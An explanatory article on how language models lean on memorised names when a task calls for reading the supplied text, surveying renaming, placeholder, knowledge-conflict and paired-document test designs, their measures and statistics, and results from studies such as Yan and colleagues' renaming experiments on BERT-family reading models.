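# Reliance on memorised entities in language models under distribution shift

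## What does it mean for a model to rely on a memorised name?

A language model is a computer program trained on a very large body of writing to predict text. During training, it also picks up facts and associations about particular people, places, companies and products. Reliance on memorised entities is the tendency to answer from what the model has stored about a name when the task calls for using the text supplied with the question. Researchers usually check for this by changing the names in a test while keeping the reasoning the same. If accuracy falls, the original answers probably depended partly on the names.

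In *On the Robustness of Reading Comprehension Models to Entity Renaming*, Yan, Xiao and colleagues (2021) renamed entities in reading tests. They inferred that a model that relies too heavily on names may also do badly when facts about the world change, or when people ask about someone or something new. The inference is reasonable, but a renamed test item only approximates those situations, and whether the failure carries over to them needs to be tested separately.

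### Where a model's knowledge of names comes from

In pretraining, the first stage of training, developers hide parts of ordinary text and adjust the model's internal numbers, called weights, to make the hidden parts more probable guesses. Many models learn to predict the next word, but BERT, which Google released in 2018, learns to fill in blanks. Its training procedure masks some pieces of words and has the model recover them (Poerner, Waltinger and Schütze, 2019, *E-BERT*). Nobody labels any facts, but a model that must complete many sentences about Hungary and its capital does best if its weights favour "Budapest", so the fact ends up in the weights.

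Researchers call what a model stores this way its parametric knowledge, after "parameters", another word for weights. *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (2019) tested the large version of BERT on filling in blanks, with no further training and no documents to search. Its first ten guesses included the right answer 57.1% of the time, compared with 63.5% for a dedicated question-answering system. Larger models recall more. In *Memory vs. Context?* (2026), Fouilhé, Asher and Muller had 31 models complete simple statements about subjects such as capitals, authors and company founders. In the Pythia family, accuracy rose from 13% at 160 million weights to 53% at 12 billion.

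Developers can apply a pretrained model to a task in two ways. Fine-tuning continues training on labelled examples of the task, which changes the model's weights. Yan and colleagues fine-tuned BERT and two related models on sets of roughly 43,000 to 106,000 questions, each paired with a passage, to mark where the answer starts and ends in the passage. Prompting puts instructions in the input and leaves the weights unchanged. *Nationality and Region Prediction from Names* (2026) describes two common kinds of prompt. A zero-shot prompt contains only the task description and the item to solve, while a few-shot prompt adds a few solved examples.

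The difference between fine-tuned and prompted models matters because a fine-tuned model can learn patterns involving names from the task's training set as well as from pretraining. A prompted model has not been fine-tuned on that dataset, so the dataset's quirks should affect it less.

A named entity is a person, place, organisation, product or work that a text refers to by a proper name. Context is the text given to the model along with the question, such as a news article or a contract. A closed-book question comes with no such text, so the model can answer it only from parametric knowledge. In a reading task, the answer should come from the context.

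### Entity knowledge and name clues

Suppose a passage about a novel mentions several people, and a model is asked which British author wrote the novel. The model answers Jack Higgins. That is correct if the passage credits him with the book, but the model might have given the same answer whatever the passage contained.

Yan and colleagues, who give this example, describe two ways it could happen. The model may have stored the fact that Higgins is a British author. Facts about the bearer of a name, such as Michelle Obama being married to Barack Obama, are entity knowledge. Alternatively, the model may have learned during fine-tuning that whenever this name appears and the question asks for an author, the name is the answer. This is a name clue, a hint carried by the name as a string of letters, and it would work just as well for a model with no information about the man. Name clues also include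 a name's likely gender or nationality (for example, "Barack Obama" is probably a man's name) and whether it looks like the name of a person, a company or a town.

A test score does not show whether a model remembers a fact about a name or guesses it from the spelling. Poerner and colleagues showed this with questions about the native language of French-speaking actors. BERT answered "French" for Jean Marais, but "Italian" for Daniel Ceccaldi, whose surname looks Italian, and "Albanian" for Orane Demazis. The researchers then took a standard set of factual questions and deleted those in which the name gave the answer away. BERT's accuracy fell from 29.2% to 20.2%. A version of BERT that received a code for each entity in place of the spelled-out name fell only from 29.1% to 28.2%, so the deleted questions were not simply the easy ones. A good part of BERT's apparent factual knowledge was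 therefore guesswork from spelling.

Guessing from a name is not a fault in itself. *Nationality and Region Prediction from Names* prompts language models for the most likely nationality given only a name, and one of its prompts first has the model analyse the name's sounds, suffixes and etymology. Guessing becomes a problem when the context gives a definite answer and the model answers from the name instead.

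### Changed facts and new names

Distribution shift is a difference between a model's training data and the data it receives in use. It takes two forms with names. Facts about a known entity can change, as when a company appoints a new chief executive. The model can also receive the name of an entity that was not in its training data, such as a company founded after the data was collected.

When a fact changes, the stored association still points to the old answer. Fouilhé and colleagues give the example of football's World Cup. Argentina's men were world champions from 2022 until they lost the 2026 final to Spain, so a model trained on text from those years is likely to link "world champions" with Argentina. That link was correct throughout training, and nothing in the weights marks it as a fact that can change.

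A model has no memorised answer for a new entity, so its errors must arise in another way. It has only clues from the name, and these can be poor. For example, a start-up named after its founder may look like a person. If the passage also mentions a famous firm in the same business, the model may choose that firm because it was so often the correct answer before.

Statisticians have a compact way of putting what the two cases share. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) divides each input $x$ into a core part $x^c$ and a spurious part $x^s$. Given the correct label $y$, the core part follows the same distribution in training and in use, and the spurious part does not:

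$$P_{\text{train}}(x^c \mid y) = P_{\text{test}}(x^c \mid y), \qquad P_{\text{train}}(x^s \mid y) \neq P_{\text{test}}(x^s \mid y).$$

In the novel example, every name in the passage is a candidate answer. The label $y$ records whether the candidate is right, the core part $x^c$ is what the passage contains about the candidate, and $x^s$ is the name. The core part is stable because writers credit authors in much the same words from year to year. How often the right answer is Jack Higgins depends on who collected the questions and when, and it can drop to zero.

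In statistics, a correlation is spurious if neither variable causes the other, but machine-learning papers usually use the word in a broader sense. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, reviewed 287 machine-learning papers and found that only 12 used the causal sense. In 126 papers a correlation counted as spurious because it failed to generalise to new data, and in 104 because it was irrelevant to the task. Others called a correlation spurious because a person would not use it or because it did harm. A stock example of a spurious correlation is an image classifier that tells cows from camels by the background, grass or sand, and so mistakes a cow in the desert for a camel. Bell and Wang conclude that spuriousness is rarely a property of the data alone, since it depends on what the developer wanted.

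For names, the relevance and generalisation senses together give a workable definition. Reliance on a cue is spurious if the cue was correlated with the right answer in training but does not determine it in the current task. Whether reliance is spurious therefore depends on the task, and the same stored fact about Higgins is a good basis for answering a closed-book question.

A model that relies on memorised names can do well on test data that resembles its training data, then fail under distribution shift. *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025) uses the established term shortcut learning for this pattern. It adds that errors of this kind tend to come with high confidence, which makes them hard to catch, and that they persist in larger models.

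### An early attempt to take the names away

Concern about models relying on memorised names predates pretrained language models. In 2015 Hermann and colleagues at DeepMind built a reading test from more than a million questions about CNN and *Daily Mail* articles. Each question was a bullet point from an article's summary with one name blanked out. A system that had seen enough headlines could fill some blanks without reading the article; for instance, few illnesses fit a headline about fish oil and the prostate. The team therefore replaced the named entities in each article with arbitrarily numbered placeholders, so that a system could no longer use what it had stored about a name.

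Chen, Bolton and Manning (2016), in *A Thorough Examination of the CNN/Daily Mail Reading Comprehension Task*, found the case for placeholders convincing but thought they made the task somewhat artificial. Human readers also use what they know, and found some items very difficult or impossible without it. The placeholders did not force a system to read in any deep sense, because they left other shortcuts in place. Chen and colleagues built a simple classifier, and its performance dropped most when they removed the feature that matched the words next to the blank with the words next to a placeholder in the article.

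*Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026) extends the replacement of names from testing to pretraining. It replaces names with placeholders throughout the training text and trains models from scratch on the result, so that they would not learn facts attached to names. When the models are used, software makes the same replacement in the question and its context, then restores the names in the answer.

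### Ignorance and over-reliance

An outdated answer shows reliance on memory, in the sense used here, only if the model had access to newer information. Suppose a model's training data ends in June and a new minister takes office in September. If the model is asked in October who holds the post, with no other text in the context, it names the predecessor because it lacks the information, and handling its evidence differently would not have helped. If it gives the same answer when the context includes a report of the appointment, it has the information and is over-relying on memory.

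In January 2026, United States forces captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro. CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web* (2026) recounts that *Wired* asked ChatGPT about the capture within hours, and the chatbot flatly denied that it had happened. The information was missing from that version's training data, which ended at its knowledge cutoff of September 2024. Two days after the raid, researchers at Columbia University's Tow Center asked ChatGPT the same question, and this time it searched the web and answered correctly. CJR fairly blames the product for not searching the first time, but the episode is weak evidence of over-reliance on memory, because the model used the news once it was in the context.

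Between these two cases is a third, in which a model may have stored both the old office-holder and the new one because its training text spans many years. *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (Hossain, Saha and colleagues, 2026) tested for this in four fairly small models, using 8,746 changes of office-holder such as heads of government, chief executives and sports coaches. Where a model was shown to be able to produce the newer name, it still defaulted to the older one in 4% to 10% of cases, depending on the model. Adding a date to the question brought out the newer name in 61% to 81% of those conflicts. The model in this case neither lacks the fact nor ignores a text, but a test that scores only whether the answer is up to date would count all three kinds of failure together.

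A model can also seem faithful to its context only because it has no memorised fact to compete with it. Fouilhé and colleagues gave models a false statement, for example that London is the capital of Poland, and checked whether the answer followed the statement or memory. On questions about who wrote a book, the smaller models almost never answered from memory. But without the false statement, the GPT-2 models and the Pythia models up to 2.8 billion weights named the right author 0% of the time. They had no stored answer to compete with the statement, so following it was weak evidence that they favour context over memory. For capitals and official languages, models above about 1.4 billion weights recalled at least 85% of the facts, so the false statements did conflict with what they had stored. Any claim that a model over-relies on an old fact therefore needs a check that the model had stored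 the fact.

The check is different for new entities, such as a company founded after the model's training cutoff. The model cannot be expected to know the company, but if the passage contains everything the question requires, the question should be no harder than the same question about a famous company. Not knowing the company therefore does not excuse a lower score.

### What would make the failure general

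Calling this a general failure of language models would require seeing it in more than one kind of task, in more than one generation of models including the current one, and under both forms of shift. The effect would also have to be large enough to matter.

Researchers can easily neglect to test current models. Bowman (2021), in *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, warned that researchers kept citing the failures of old systems as if they held for new ones. His main example is a 2017 experiment that fooled reading systems by adding misleading sentences to the passages. The best system in that experiment scored 39 out of 100 on the harder of two such tests; by 2019 a newer model scored 69. Bowman also sampled ten papers from a 2021 conference that analysed pretrained models, and none of them covered a model released after the summer of 2019. Much of the early evidence on names comes from BERT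 and its relatives, so it too may not hold for current models. However, when Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026), in *MemoReason*, tested nine recent models on documents with invented names and figures, all nine did worse on reasoning questions whose answers changed with the document.

Evidence about one form of shift cannot replace evidence about the other. In the *MemoReason* tests, models that failed on the invented version of a document rarely gave the answer that was true of the real one. Recalled facts therefore caused few of the errors with unfamiliar names, so a remedy for stale facts might not help with new names.

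How large a drop after renaming must be to count as reliance is a matter of judgement, but the effect of rewording a question gives some sense of scale. When Fouilhé and colleagues kept the false statement the same and changed only the phrasing of the question, the share of answers Qwen3-14B gave from memory moved by as much as 95 percentage points. They concluded that results from a single template and dataset risk overstating how general an effect is. A drop of a few points after renaming is therefore weak evidence of reliance unless it holds across several phrasings.

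## How is this reliance measured?

Researchers use five main test designs to measure reliance on names. Each weakens the link between a name and what the model has stored about it, then measures any change in the model's answers. Because the designs also change other things, the same model can look dependent on names in one test and not in another.

### Renaming with real names or random strings

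Yan and colleagues used software to rename entities. It found the named entity in the answer, marked the parts it could replace, such as a male first name or a city, and drew a substitute of the same kind from a list. It then swapped in the substitute throughout the passage, the question and the answer key. The correct answer therefore has a new name but stays in the same place in the passage.

The meaning of a drop in accuracy depends on where the new names come from. Names taken from other answers in the same test set break the link to facts about the original person but keep most of the clues in the name itself, so a drop with these names suggests lost entity knowledge. Yan and colleagues also used names from public databases, such as US name records, and random strings such as "Uqlcs". If accuracy falls further with these, the model has trouble with unfamiliar names in themselves.

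This design cannot show whether the model would have repeated the old answer, because the models tested could only select words from the passage, which no longer contained the old name. Real names used as substitutes can also have their own associations.

### Typed placeholders

Typed placeholders show what kind of thing the name referred to, unlike the numbered placeholders in the DeepMind test. *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks* (McKenna, Li and colleagues, 2023) used them in a task where the model judges whether one statement follows from another. "India exports tons of rice" became "location X exports tons of food Y". The type has to stay because it can determine what the verb means, as "run" means different things when applied to an organisation and to software.

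The placeholder version was the baseline. The other versions used random real names of the same type, drawn from either the 5% most common or the 5% least common names in a decade of news. The names make no difference to the logic, so if accuracy differs between versions, the model is reacting to the names. However, placeholders are a poor stand-in for new entities, because "Location X" identifies X as a place, while the name of a new company may not look like a company name.

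### Substituting the answer

In *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021) changed the answer in the passage but kept the question the same. For example, one question was whom the United States fought in the First World War, and they replaced "Germany" with "Taiwan" in a passage about the declaration of war. This creates a knowledge conflict, in which the context gives one answer and the model's parametric knowledge another. If the model still answers "Germany", a word no longer in the passage, it must be drawing on what it has stored. As a control, the team also swapped in other names for the same entity, such as "Simon Peter" for "Saint Peter", which changes the wording without creating a conflict.

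The weakness is that the edited passages are false. Kortukov, Rubinstein and colleagues (2024), in *Studying Large Language Model Behaviors Under Context-Memory Conflicts With Real Documents*, point out that people usually supply documents to correct a model that is wrong. They therefore kept only the questions that a model got wrong without any text, then asked them again with a genuine document containing the right answer. Models stuck to their old answers much less often than in the 2021 study. The genuine text may not be the only reason. The models were also newer, and some of the wrong answers may have been guesses, which should be easier to displace than well-learned facts.

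A genuine document may mention the model's wrong remembered answer for an unrelated reason, and this can lead the model to repeat it. Substitution hides this failure because it removes every mention of the remembered answer.

### Text written after the cutoff

Text about events after a model's knowledge cutoff contains new facts and new names without any editing, so it comes closest to the distribution shift that matters in practice. But the cutoff is often hard to determine. In *LLMLagBench*, Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) asked a range of models 1,713 questions about dated news events and looked for sudden drops in the scores. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the drop came in September 2023, though the company gave the cutoff as July 2024. Several models had two drops, possibly from different stages of training. *Dated Data* (2024) traces such mismatches partly to duplicated documents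 and to old text in newer collections of web pages. A question about an event before the official cutoff may therefore cover something that barely appears in the model's training data.

Whether accuracy drops after the training cutoff also depends on the type of question. In *Test of Time*, Zhang, Dev and colleagues (2025) built two tests from the same dated research papers. Accuracy mostly fell after the cutoff when models filled in blanks in the abstracts, but not when they answered multi-step questions that another model had written from the papers' theorems. The absence of a drop is therefore weak evidence that a model does not rely on memorised text. A drop is also hard to interpret, because the later questions are different and may be harder.

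### Paired real and invented documents

A paired design matches each real document with one or more invented versions that have the same structure and questions. Tighidet and colleagues marked the names, numbers and dates in 100 Wikipedia introductions, wrote rules for replacing them, and generated ten invented versions of each document. In *SynthWorlds*, Gu, Bhat and colleagues (2025) made the invented documents first. They renamed the entities in a network of real facts, had a language model write documents about this invented world, and then put the real names back to make the matching set.

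Gu and colleagues explain that invented documents alone would not be enough, because a model that fails on them may lack background knowledge it normally uses, or the reasoning may be too hard. Testing the model on the matching real documents separates these possibilities. It does not show why the scores differ, though, since knowledge may raise the score on the real version or strange names may lower it on the invented one. Tighidet and colleagues replaced numbers and dates as well as names in their main test, so its result does not reflect the effect of names alone.

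### Four measures

Let $A_{\text{real}}$ be a model's accuracy with real names and $A_{\text{inv}}$ its accuracy on the same questions with invented ones. The familiarity gap is the difference between them, and the error ratio is the factor by which errors grow:

$$\text{familiarity gap} = A_{\text{real}} - A_{\text{inv}}, \qquad \text{error ratio} = \frac{1 - A_{\text{inv}}}{1 - A_{\text{real}}}.$$

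The other two measures look at what the model answered. Let $p_o$ be the number of answers that match the original, remembered fact, and $p_s$ the number that match the substitute in the text. Longpre and colleagues define

$$\text{memorisation ratio} = \frac{p_o}{p_o + p_s}.$$

The ratio includes only questions that the model answered correctly before the substitution, which is a rough check that it had stored the original fact. Without this check, a low ratio is ambiguous, as *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models* (2024) notes. In *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023) filter more strictly by showing the model its own recalled explanation and dropping the question if its answer changes.

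The shortcut rate, from Tighidet and colleagues, covers only the errors on invented versions:

$$\text{shortcut rate} = \frac{\text{errors that give the real-world answer}}{\text{all errors on invented versions}}.$$

Suppose two models, A and B, each answer 1,000 paired questions whose right answer differs between the two versions. Suppose also that each model repeats the real-world answer only where it got the real version right.

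| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct on the real version | 960 | 620 |
| Correct on the invented version | 920 | 610 |
| Correct on both | 912 | 500 |
| Real-world answer given to the invented version | 8 | 39 |
| Familiarity gap | 4 points | 1 point |
| Error ratio | 80/40 = 2.0 | 390/380 = 1.03 |
| Memorisation ratio | 8/(8 + 912) = 0.9% | 39/(39 + 500) = 7.2% |
| Shortcut rate | 8/80 = 10% | 39/390 = 10% |

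Although Model A's gap is only 4 points, its error rate is twice as high on unfamiliar companies as on famous ones.

Model B has a smaller gap and almost no increase in errors, but it is clearly the worse model. It gets nearly 40% of the questions wrong whatever the names are, so it has fewer correct answers to lose. Its gap is also small because changes in its answers nearly cancelled out. When the names changed, it lost 120 correct answers and gained 110 others. Accuracy on the invented version should therefore always be reported with the gap. The error ratio also needs care, because a handful of extra mistakes can triple it for a nearly perfect model.

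The two recall measures also give different results. Models A and B each give the real-world answer in one in ten of their errors on invented versions, but B's memorisation ratio is eight times as high because B errs far more often. The ratio also excludes answers that match neither fact. Model A gave such an answer to 40 of the 48 questions it got right with real names but wrong in the invented version.

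### Pairs and whole documents

Some questions are hard whatever names they contain. If the same question appears in both versions, subtracting one score from the other cancels much of that difficulty. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for comparing two models on the same questions, and it works equally well for one model on two versions. Let $d_i$ be the score on the real version of question $i$ minus the score on the invented one, and $\bar d$ the average over all $n$ questions, which is the familiarity gap. The standard error, a measure of how much chance affects that average, is

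$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n(n-1)} \sum_i (d_i - \bar d)^2},$$

and a 95% confidence interval is roughly $\bar d \pm 1.96 \times SE$. For model A this gives a gap between 2.6 and 5.4 points. Treating the two versions as unrelated tests would widen the interval to 1.9 to 6.1. In some evaluations the benefit is larger still: *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) reports that pairing can reveal differences several times smaller. Model B's paired interval runs from −2.0 to 4.0, so it is not even clear that B's gap is smaller than A's.

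These intervals are still too narrow if several questions share a document. A model that misreads one invented document may miss most of its questions, and the formula would treat those misses as independent. Miller found that accounting for shared documents roughly tripled the standard error on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions on 588 passages. If model A's standard error also tripled, its interval would run from about −0.3 to 8.3, which includes zero, so the gap could be due to chance.

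The usual solution is to resample whole documents, as Tighidet and colleagues did. A program randomly draws as many documents as the original set contains, with repeats allowed. It keeps every question and invented version that belongs to each drawn document, then recalculates the gap. It repeats this thousands of times, and the middle 95% of the results form the confidence interval. Many evaluations use less careful methods. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that standard errors in typical evaluations are 40 to 60% too small.

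### Other reasons for a drop

Even a precisely measured gap may have little to do with memorised entities, because spelling can also cause one. Language models read text as tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words, and they tend to split rare names into more pieces. *Broken Words, Broken Performance* (2025) found that models generally do better when no word in the input is split. *Nichelle and Nancy* (2023) found that a first name's token length correlates with the race and gender associated with the name, and that each has its own effect. In TriviaQA, one of the datasets Yan and colleagues used, 21% of the tokens in the original answer names had never appeared in an answer during fine-tuning, compared with 93% for database names and 100% for random strings. A drop with random strings is therefore partly a reaction to odd spelling. Pronounceable invented names reduce the problem,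 and matching their token length to the originals would reduce it further.

Replacing entities automatically also introduces errors. When Longpre and colleagues checked their items by hand, human readers found the expected answer in 91% of the original passages but in only 82% of those with a substitute from the same dataset. So some of a model's drop on such items also occurs in people. Model A's gap is so small that 40 broken questions in 1,000 could produce all of it. Careful checking takes a lot of work. Tighidet and colleagues had an AI system draft their questions and answers, and people had to correct almost half of them.

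A replacement can be correct on its own and still make the document inconsistent. If Toronto becomes Metrovale, the University of Toronto has to become the University of Metrovale, and Gu and colleagues built their renaming method to keep such links. In an example from Xie and colleagues, a sentence edited to make London the capital of the USA still mentioned the Washington Monument. ChatGPT answered "Washington D.C.", which may show reliance on memorised facts or a reasonable response to an inconsistent text. Xie and colleagues instead had a language model write coherent false passages, and models followed those far more often. But some of these passages also cited official websites, so they were more persuasive as well as more coherent.

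Replacing numbers and dates raises similar problems. A careless replacement could make a historical figure live to 800, or result in a text that gives a total of fourteen casualties and then lists nine injured and seven dead. Tighidet and colleagues wrote rules to keep totals, the order of events and plausible ranges intact, and used a solver to find values that satisfied all the rules.

When the real and invented questions are separate sets, one set may again be harder than the other. Tighidet and colleagues make this criticism of CofCA, an earlier benchmark that used different passages and questions for the two conditions. The gap in scores between the conditions could come entirely from the invented set being harder.

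All these faults can make reliance look larger than it is. Reliance can also look smaller than it is if the model can work out the original name from the surrounding text, because it may still use what it knows about the entity. A passage about "the greatest sprinter" points to one man whatever name it uses, so Tighidet and colleagues softened such descriptions. Even careful editing can leave clues. *Re-identification of De-identified Documents with Autoregressive Infilling* (2025) describes a system that partly recovered masked details in biographies and court cases from the remaining text and background documents. A simple check is to ask a model who the masked text is about, as *Anonymization and Information Loss* (2025) does with company documents.

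## What happened when answers in reading tests were renamed?

Yan and colleagues released their renaming experiments in 2021 and presented them at a conference in Seattle in July 2022. They tested BERT and two variants of it. RoBERTa's developers trained it for longer and on more text, while SpanBERT learns by filling in blanks several words long.

Each model was trained on one of five question-answering datasets and tested on questions from the same dataset. In three of the datasets, people had marked the answer in the passage. SQuAD contains questions that paid workers wrote about Wikipedia paragraphs, HotpotQA contains questions that require combining two such paragraphs, and Natural Questions contains real Google searches. The other two, TriviaQA and SearchQA, contain quiz questions that software matched with web text.

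The renaming software handled only people, organisations and political places such as countries and cities, which left between 2,613 questions (SQuAD) and 8,688 (SearchQA). To reduce the influence of chance, the team trained each model three times and drew the new names five times. The score is exact match, the percentage of questions for which the model selects exactly the right words. BERT scored as follows:

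| Dataset | Original names | Names from the same test | Database names | Random strings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 81.2 | 78.7 | 78.8 | 76.9 |
| Natural Questions | 64.4 | 62.0 | 62.1 | 59.0 |
| HotpotQA | 60.0 | 56.8 | 54.9 | 49.5 |
| SearchQA | 69.5 | 53.6 | 50.2 | 23.6 |
| TriviaQA | 73.4 | 59.0 | 50.4 | 25.4 |

When answers were replaced with names from a database, BERT's score fell by 2 to 5 points on the three human-annotated datasets, but by 19 on SearchQA and 23 on TriviaQA. Its error rate rose by about an eighth on SQuAD and nearly doubled on TriviaQA.

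Most of the new errors came from choosing the wrong entity altogether. With the original names, BERT's answer shared no words with the correct answer on about 18% of the TriviaQA questions. When random strings replaced the names, this rose to 65%.

### Lost knowledge and unfamiliar names

On TriviaQA, replacing the answers' names with others from the same test lowered BERT's score by 14.4 points, which Yan and colleagues attribute to lost entity knowledge. Names from a database lowered it by another 8.6 points and random strings by a further 25.0. The researchers attribute these additional drops to the unfamiliar form of the names.

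The separation is incomplete, because a substitute name has associations of its own. Shwartz, Rudinger and Tafjord (2020) had shown this in *You are grounded!* with 26 short question templates, each with slots for two first names. They swapped the two names and checked whether the model's answer changed. The large version of RoBERTa, fine-tuned on SQuAD, changed its answer in 9.8% of cases overall and in 34.6% of those involving the name Hillary. So replacing one real name with another may both remove helpful knowledge and introduce misleading knowledge.

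Mistakes by the renaming software also add to the 14.4-point drop in the first stage. Yan and colleagues checked 30 TriviaQA items of each type by hand, looking for errors in two steps: marking the replaceable parts of a name and making the swap. If the error rates for the two steps are added together, up to 20% of the items about people, 17% of those about organisations and 10% of those about places were faulty. If BERT failed on every faulty item it had previously answered correctly, these mistakes could explain about 12 of the 14.4 points. That is a worst case, since many faults, such as giving a man a woman's first name, leave the question answerable. The results by type are also evidence against the worst case, because places had the fewest faults but by far the largest drop. The mistakes affect the later stages less, because much the same faults occur in every renamed version.

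Unfamiliar names alone did not lower performance. On SQuAD, 94% of the tokens in the database names had never appeared in a training answer, about the same share as on TriviaQA. Yet BERT did as well on SQuAD with these names as with names from the same test. Sensitivity to unfamiliar names therefore seems to depend on the training data too.

### Why the training data mattered

*TriviaQA* (Joshi, Choi and colleagues, 2017) collected questions from quiz websites, searched for each one on Bing, and kept the web pages that contained the answer. This approach, called distant supervision, assumes that a page containing the answer also supports it. When a person checked a sample, the assumption held for about 75% of the web questions.

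One of their questions asks which 1961 commando film was inspired by the Dodecanese Campaign of the Second World War. A page that describes *The Guns of Navarone* as a 1961 war film counts as evidence even if it never mentions the campaign. During fine-tuning, the model then has to mark the title as the answer, although the passage does not connect the film to the campaign. It can do this if it stored the connection during pretraining, or if it has learned to pick this title whenever it appears. Fine-tuning strengthens whatever led to the right answer, so data like this strengthens the model's use of names.

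SearchQA has the same weakness. Dunn, Sagun and colleagues (2017) built it by taking clues from the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, collecting Google snippets for each, and dropping the clues whose snippets did not contain the answer. They then asked thirteen master's students to answer from the snippets. The group given only clues with one-word answers got 67% right, and the group that also had longer answers got 43%. BERT, with the original names, did as well as the first group, at 69.5%. The questions were not the same, and Dunn and colleagues suspected that their volunteers had got tired, but a model that does as well as people on such fragmentary text is probably using more than the text.

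Yan and colleagues offered their explanation as a hypothesis. They always trained and tested on the same dataset, so their results cannot separate the effect of poor passages in training from their effect in the test. Two other teams varied the training. Longpre and colleagues trained versions of T5, a Google model that writes its answers, on passages of differing relevance and gave every version the same test. The less relevant the training passages were, the more often the model repeated a remembered answer that the test passage contradicted. Li, Rawat and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models with Controllable Working Memory*, found that a model becomes more likely to ignore relevant passages if its training includes irrelevant ones paired with the correct answer. They also found that many TriviaQA passages that contain the answer do not support it.

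A model may also learn a shortcut before it learns to read. Lai, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Why Machine Reading Comprehension Models Learn Shortcuts?*, made two versions of the same SQuAD questions. One version had a shortcut, such as a "when" question about a passage with only one date, while the other required the model to recognise a paraphrase. BERT scored 90 out of 100 on the shortcut questions after 250 training steps, and on the others after 350. An older model, BiDAF, scored 69 on the harder questions when it had trained only on those, and 55 when 90% of its training questions had shortcuts. None of these shortcuts required remembering a particular name, but a model could plausibly learn to use a remembered name as a shortcut too.

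The two groups of datasets also differ in passage length. Fisch, Talmor and colleagues (2019), in *MRQA 2019 Shared Task*, prepared the versions that Yan and colleagues used. The passages average about 750 to 780 tokens in SearchQA and TriviaQA, but only 137 to 232 in the other three. A longer passage usually contains more names that a model could mistake for the answer. Yan and colleagues did not use NewsQA, a dataset from the same collection in which people marked the answers but the articles average 599 tokens. Renaming its answers would have helped to separate the effect of length from that of poor evidence. Natural Questions helps to rule out another explanation, that the larger drops occurred because people wrote the quiz questions without seeing the passage. People wrote the Natural Questions queries that way too, and its drop was still small.

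Because of poor evidence, part of a drop on TriviaQA may also not reflect a failure to read. If a passage does not support the answer, a model can answer only from what it knows about the name, and after renaming nobody could answer the question. But poor evidence cannot by itself explain BERT's score of 25.4% with random strings. Fisch and colleagues cut long pages to 800 tokens, which may have removed more of the evidence. Even if half the passages lacked it, BERT would have answered only about half of the remaining questions correctly. Joshi and colleagues also released 1,975 examples whose documents a person had checked, and renaming the answers in those would have given a cleaner measurement.

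### Places, model size and national origin

Replacing place names lowered scores the most. On TriviaQA, BERT's score for places fell from 76.4 to 40.1 when names from a database were substituted, a loss of 36 points, compared with 19 for people and 17 for organisations. Replacing place names also caused a 12-point drop on HotpotQA, so having people mark the answers did not fully prevent the problem.

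Yan and colleagues suggest that the models had seen too few place names to learn how to handle new ones. TriviaQA's training set has about 12,000 place names, compared with 54,000 names of people and 40,000 of organisations. Yan and colleagues also trained a program to recognise names in SQuAD passages. It recognised 84% of the original place names but only 43% of those from the database, while for people's names the figure fell from 76% to 58%. The rest of the passage may add to the difficulty, because it can still describe the original place. For example, a passage in which a new name replaces "Paris" may still mention the Seine and the French president.

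RoBERTa and SpanBERT were about equally accurate on TriviaQA with the original names, at 78.6 and 79.1. Both lost 10.8 points when the names were replaced with others from the same test, which suggests that they relied on entity knowledge to a similar extent. With random strings as names, RoBERTa fell to 35.6 and SpanBERT only to 51.9. *SpanBERT* (Joshi, Chen and colleagues, 2019) describes how the model learns to recover a hidden run of words from the words on either side. This training would help it locate unfamiliar names from their surroundings without making it rely less on what it has learned about familiar ones.

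Larger versions of the models scored higher overall but lost about as much. With database names on TriviaQA, the smaller BERT lost 23.0 points and the larger 23.7, while SpanBERT lost 16.0 and 15.9. Shwartz and colleagues' name swaps showed no consistent trend with model size either. The larger RoBERTa changed its answer less often than the smaller one, but the larger XLNet changed its answer 14.8% of the time, compared with 7.3% for the smaller.

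The people's names in the database came from United States records, so the researchers repeated the test with French, Indian, Arabic and Chinese names in Latin script. On TriviaQA, BERT scored 54.6 with American names, 56.1 with French, 51.9 with Indian, 48.8 with Arabic and 44.8 with Chinese. The gap between American and Chinese names was smaller for SpanBERT, at 3.9 points. Among American first names, neither popularity nor being clearly male or female made a noticeable difference, so a name's rarity in the population does not seem to explain the differences between origins.

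### The test with African names

Siro and Ajayi (2023), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Machine Reading Comprehension Models*, found that 90% of the most frequent city and country names in SQuAD 2.0 were European or American. They replaced the names of people, organisations, nationalities and three kinds of place with African ones from Wikidata, a public database. They did this throughout each test question and its passage, whereas Yan and colleagues had changed only the name in the answer. They tested BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa, a newer related model, all fine-tuned on the original SQuAD 2.0.

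| Model | Smaller version | Larger version |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 75.57 → 74.42 (−1.15) | 80.83 → 79.29 (−1.54) |
| RoBERTa | 80.35 → 78.05 (−2.30) | 85.08 → 81.60 (−3.48) |
| DeBERTa | 83.84 → 80.32 (−3.52) | 88.07 → 84.14 (−3.93) |

Siro and Ajayi conclude that large models suffer less from renaming, contrary to what Yan and colleagues found. But their figures do not support this. If anything, renaming hurt the larger models slightly more. The larger versions still scored higher after renaming, but each lost more points than its smaller counterpart. Their errors also grew proportionally more. DeBERTa's rose by 33% in the larger version and 22% in the smaller one.

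The drops look small partly because about half of the SQuAD 2.0 test questions have no answer in the passage, and the model should label these unanswerable. Siro and Ajayi scored the two halves separately for the larger BERT. Its score fell from 79.41 to 71.50 on questions with an answer and rose from 82.25 to 87.06 on questions without one. With unfamiliar names, BERT declared more questions unanswerable, including some that had answers, so the rise probably doesn't mean it had become better at spotting unanswerable questions. The loss of 7.9 points on answerable questions is about three times what Yan and colleagues measured for BERT on SQuAD with database names.

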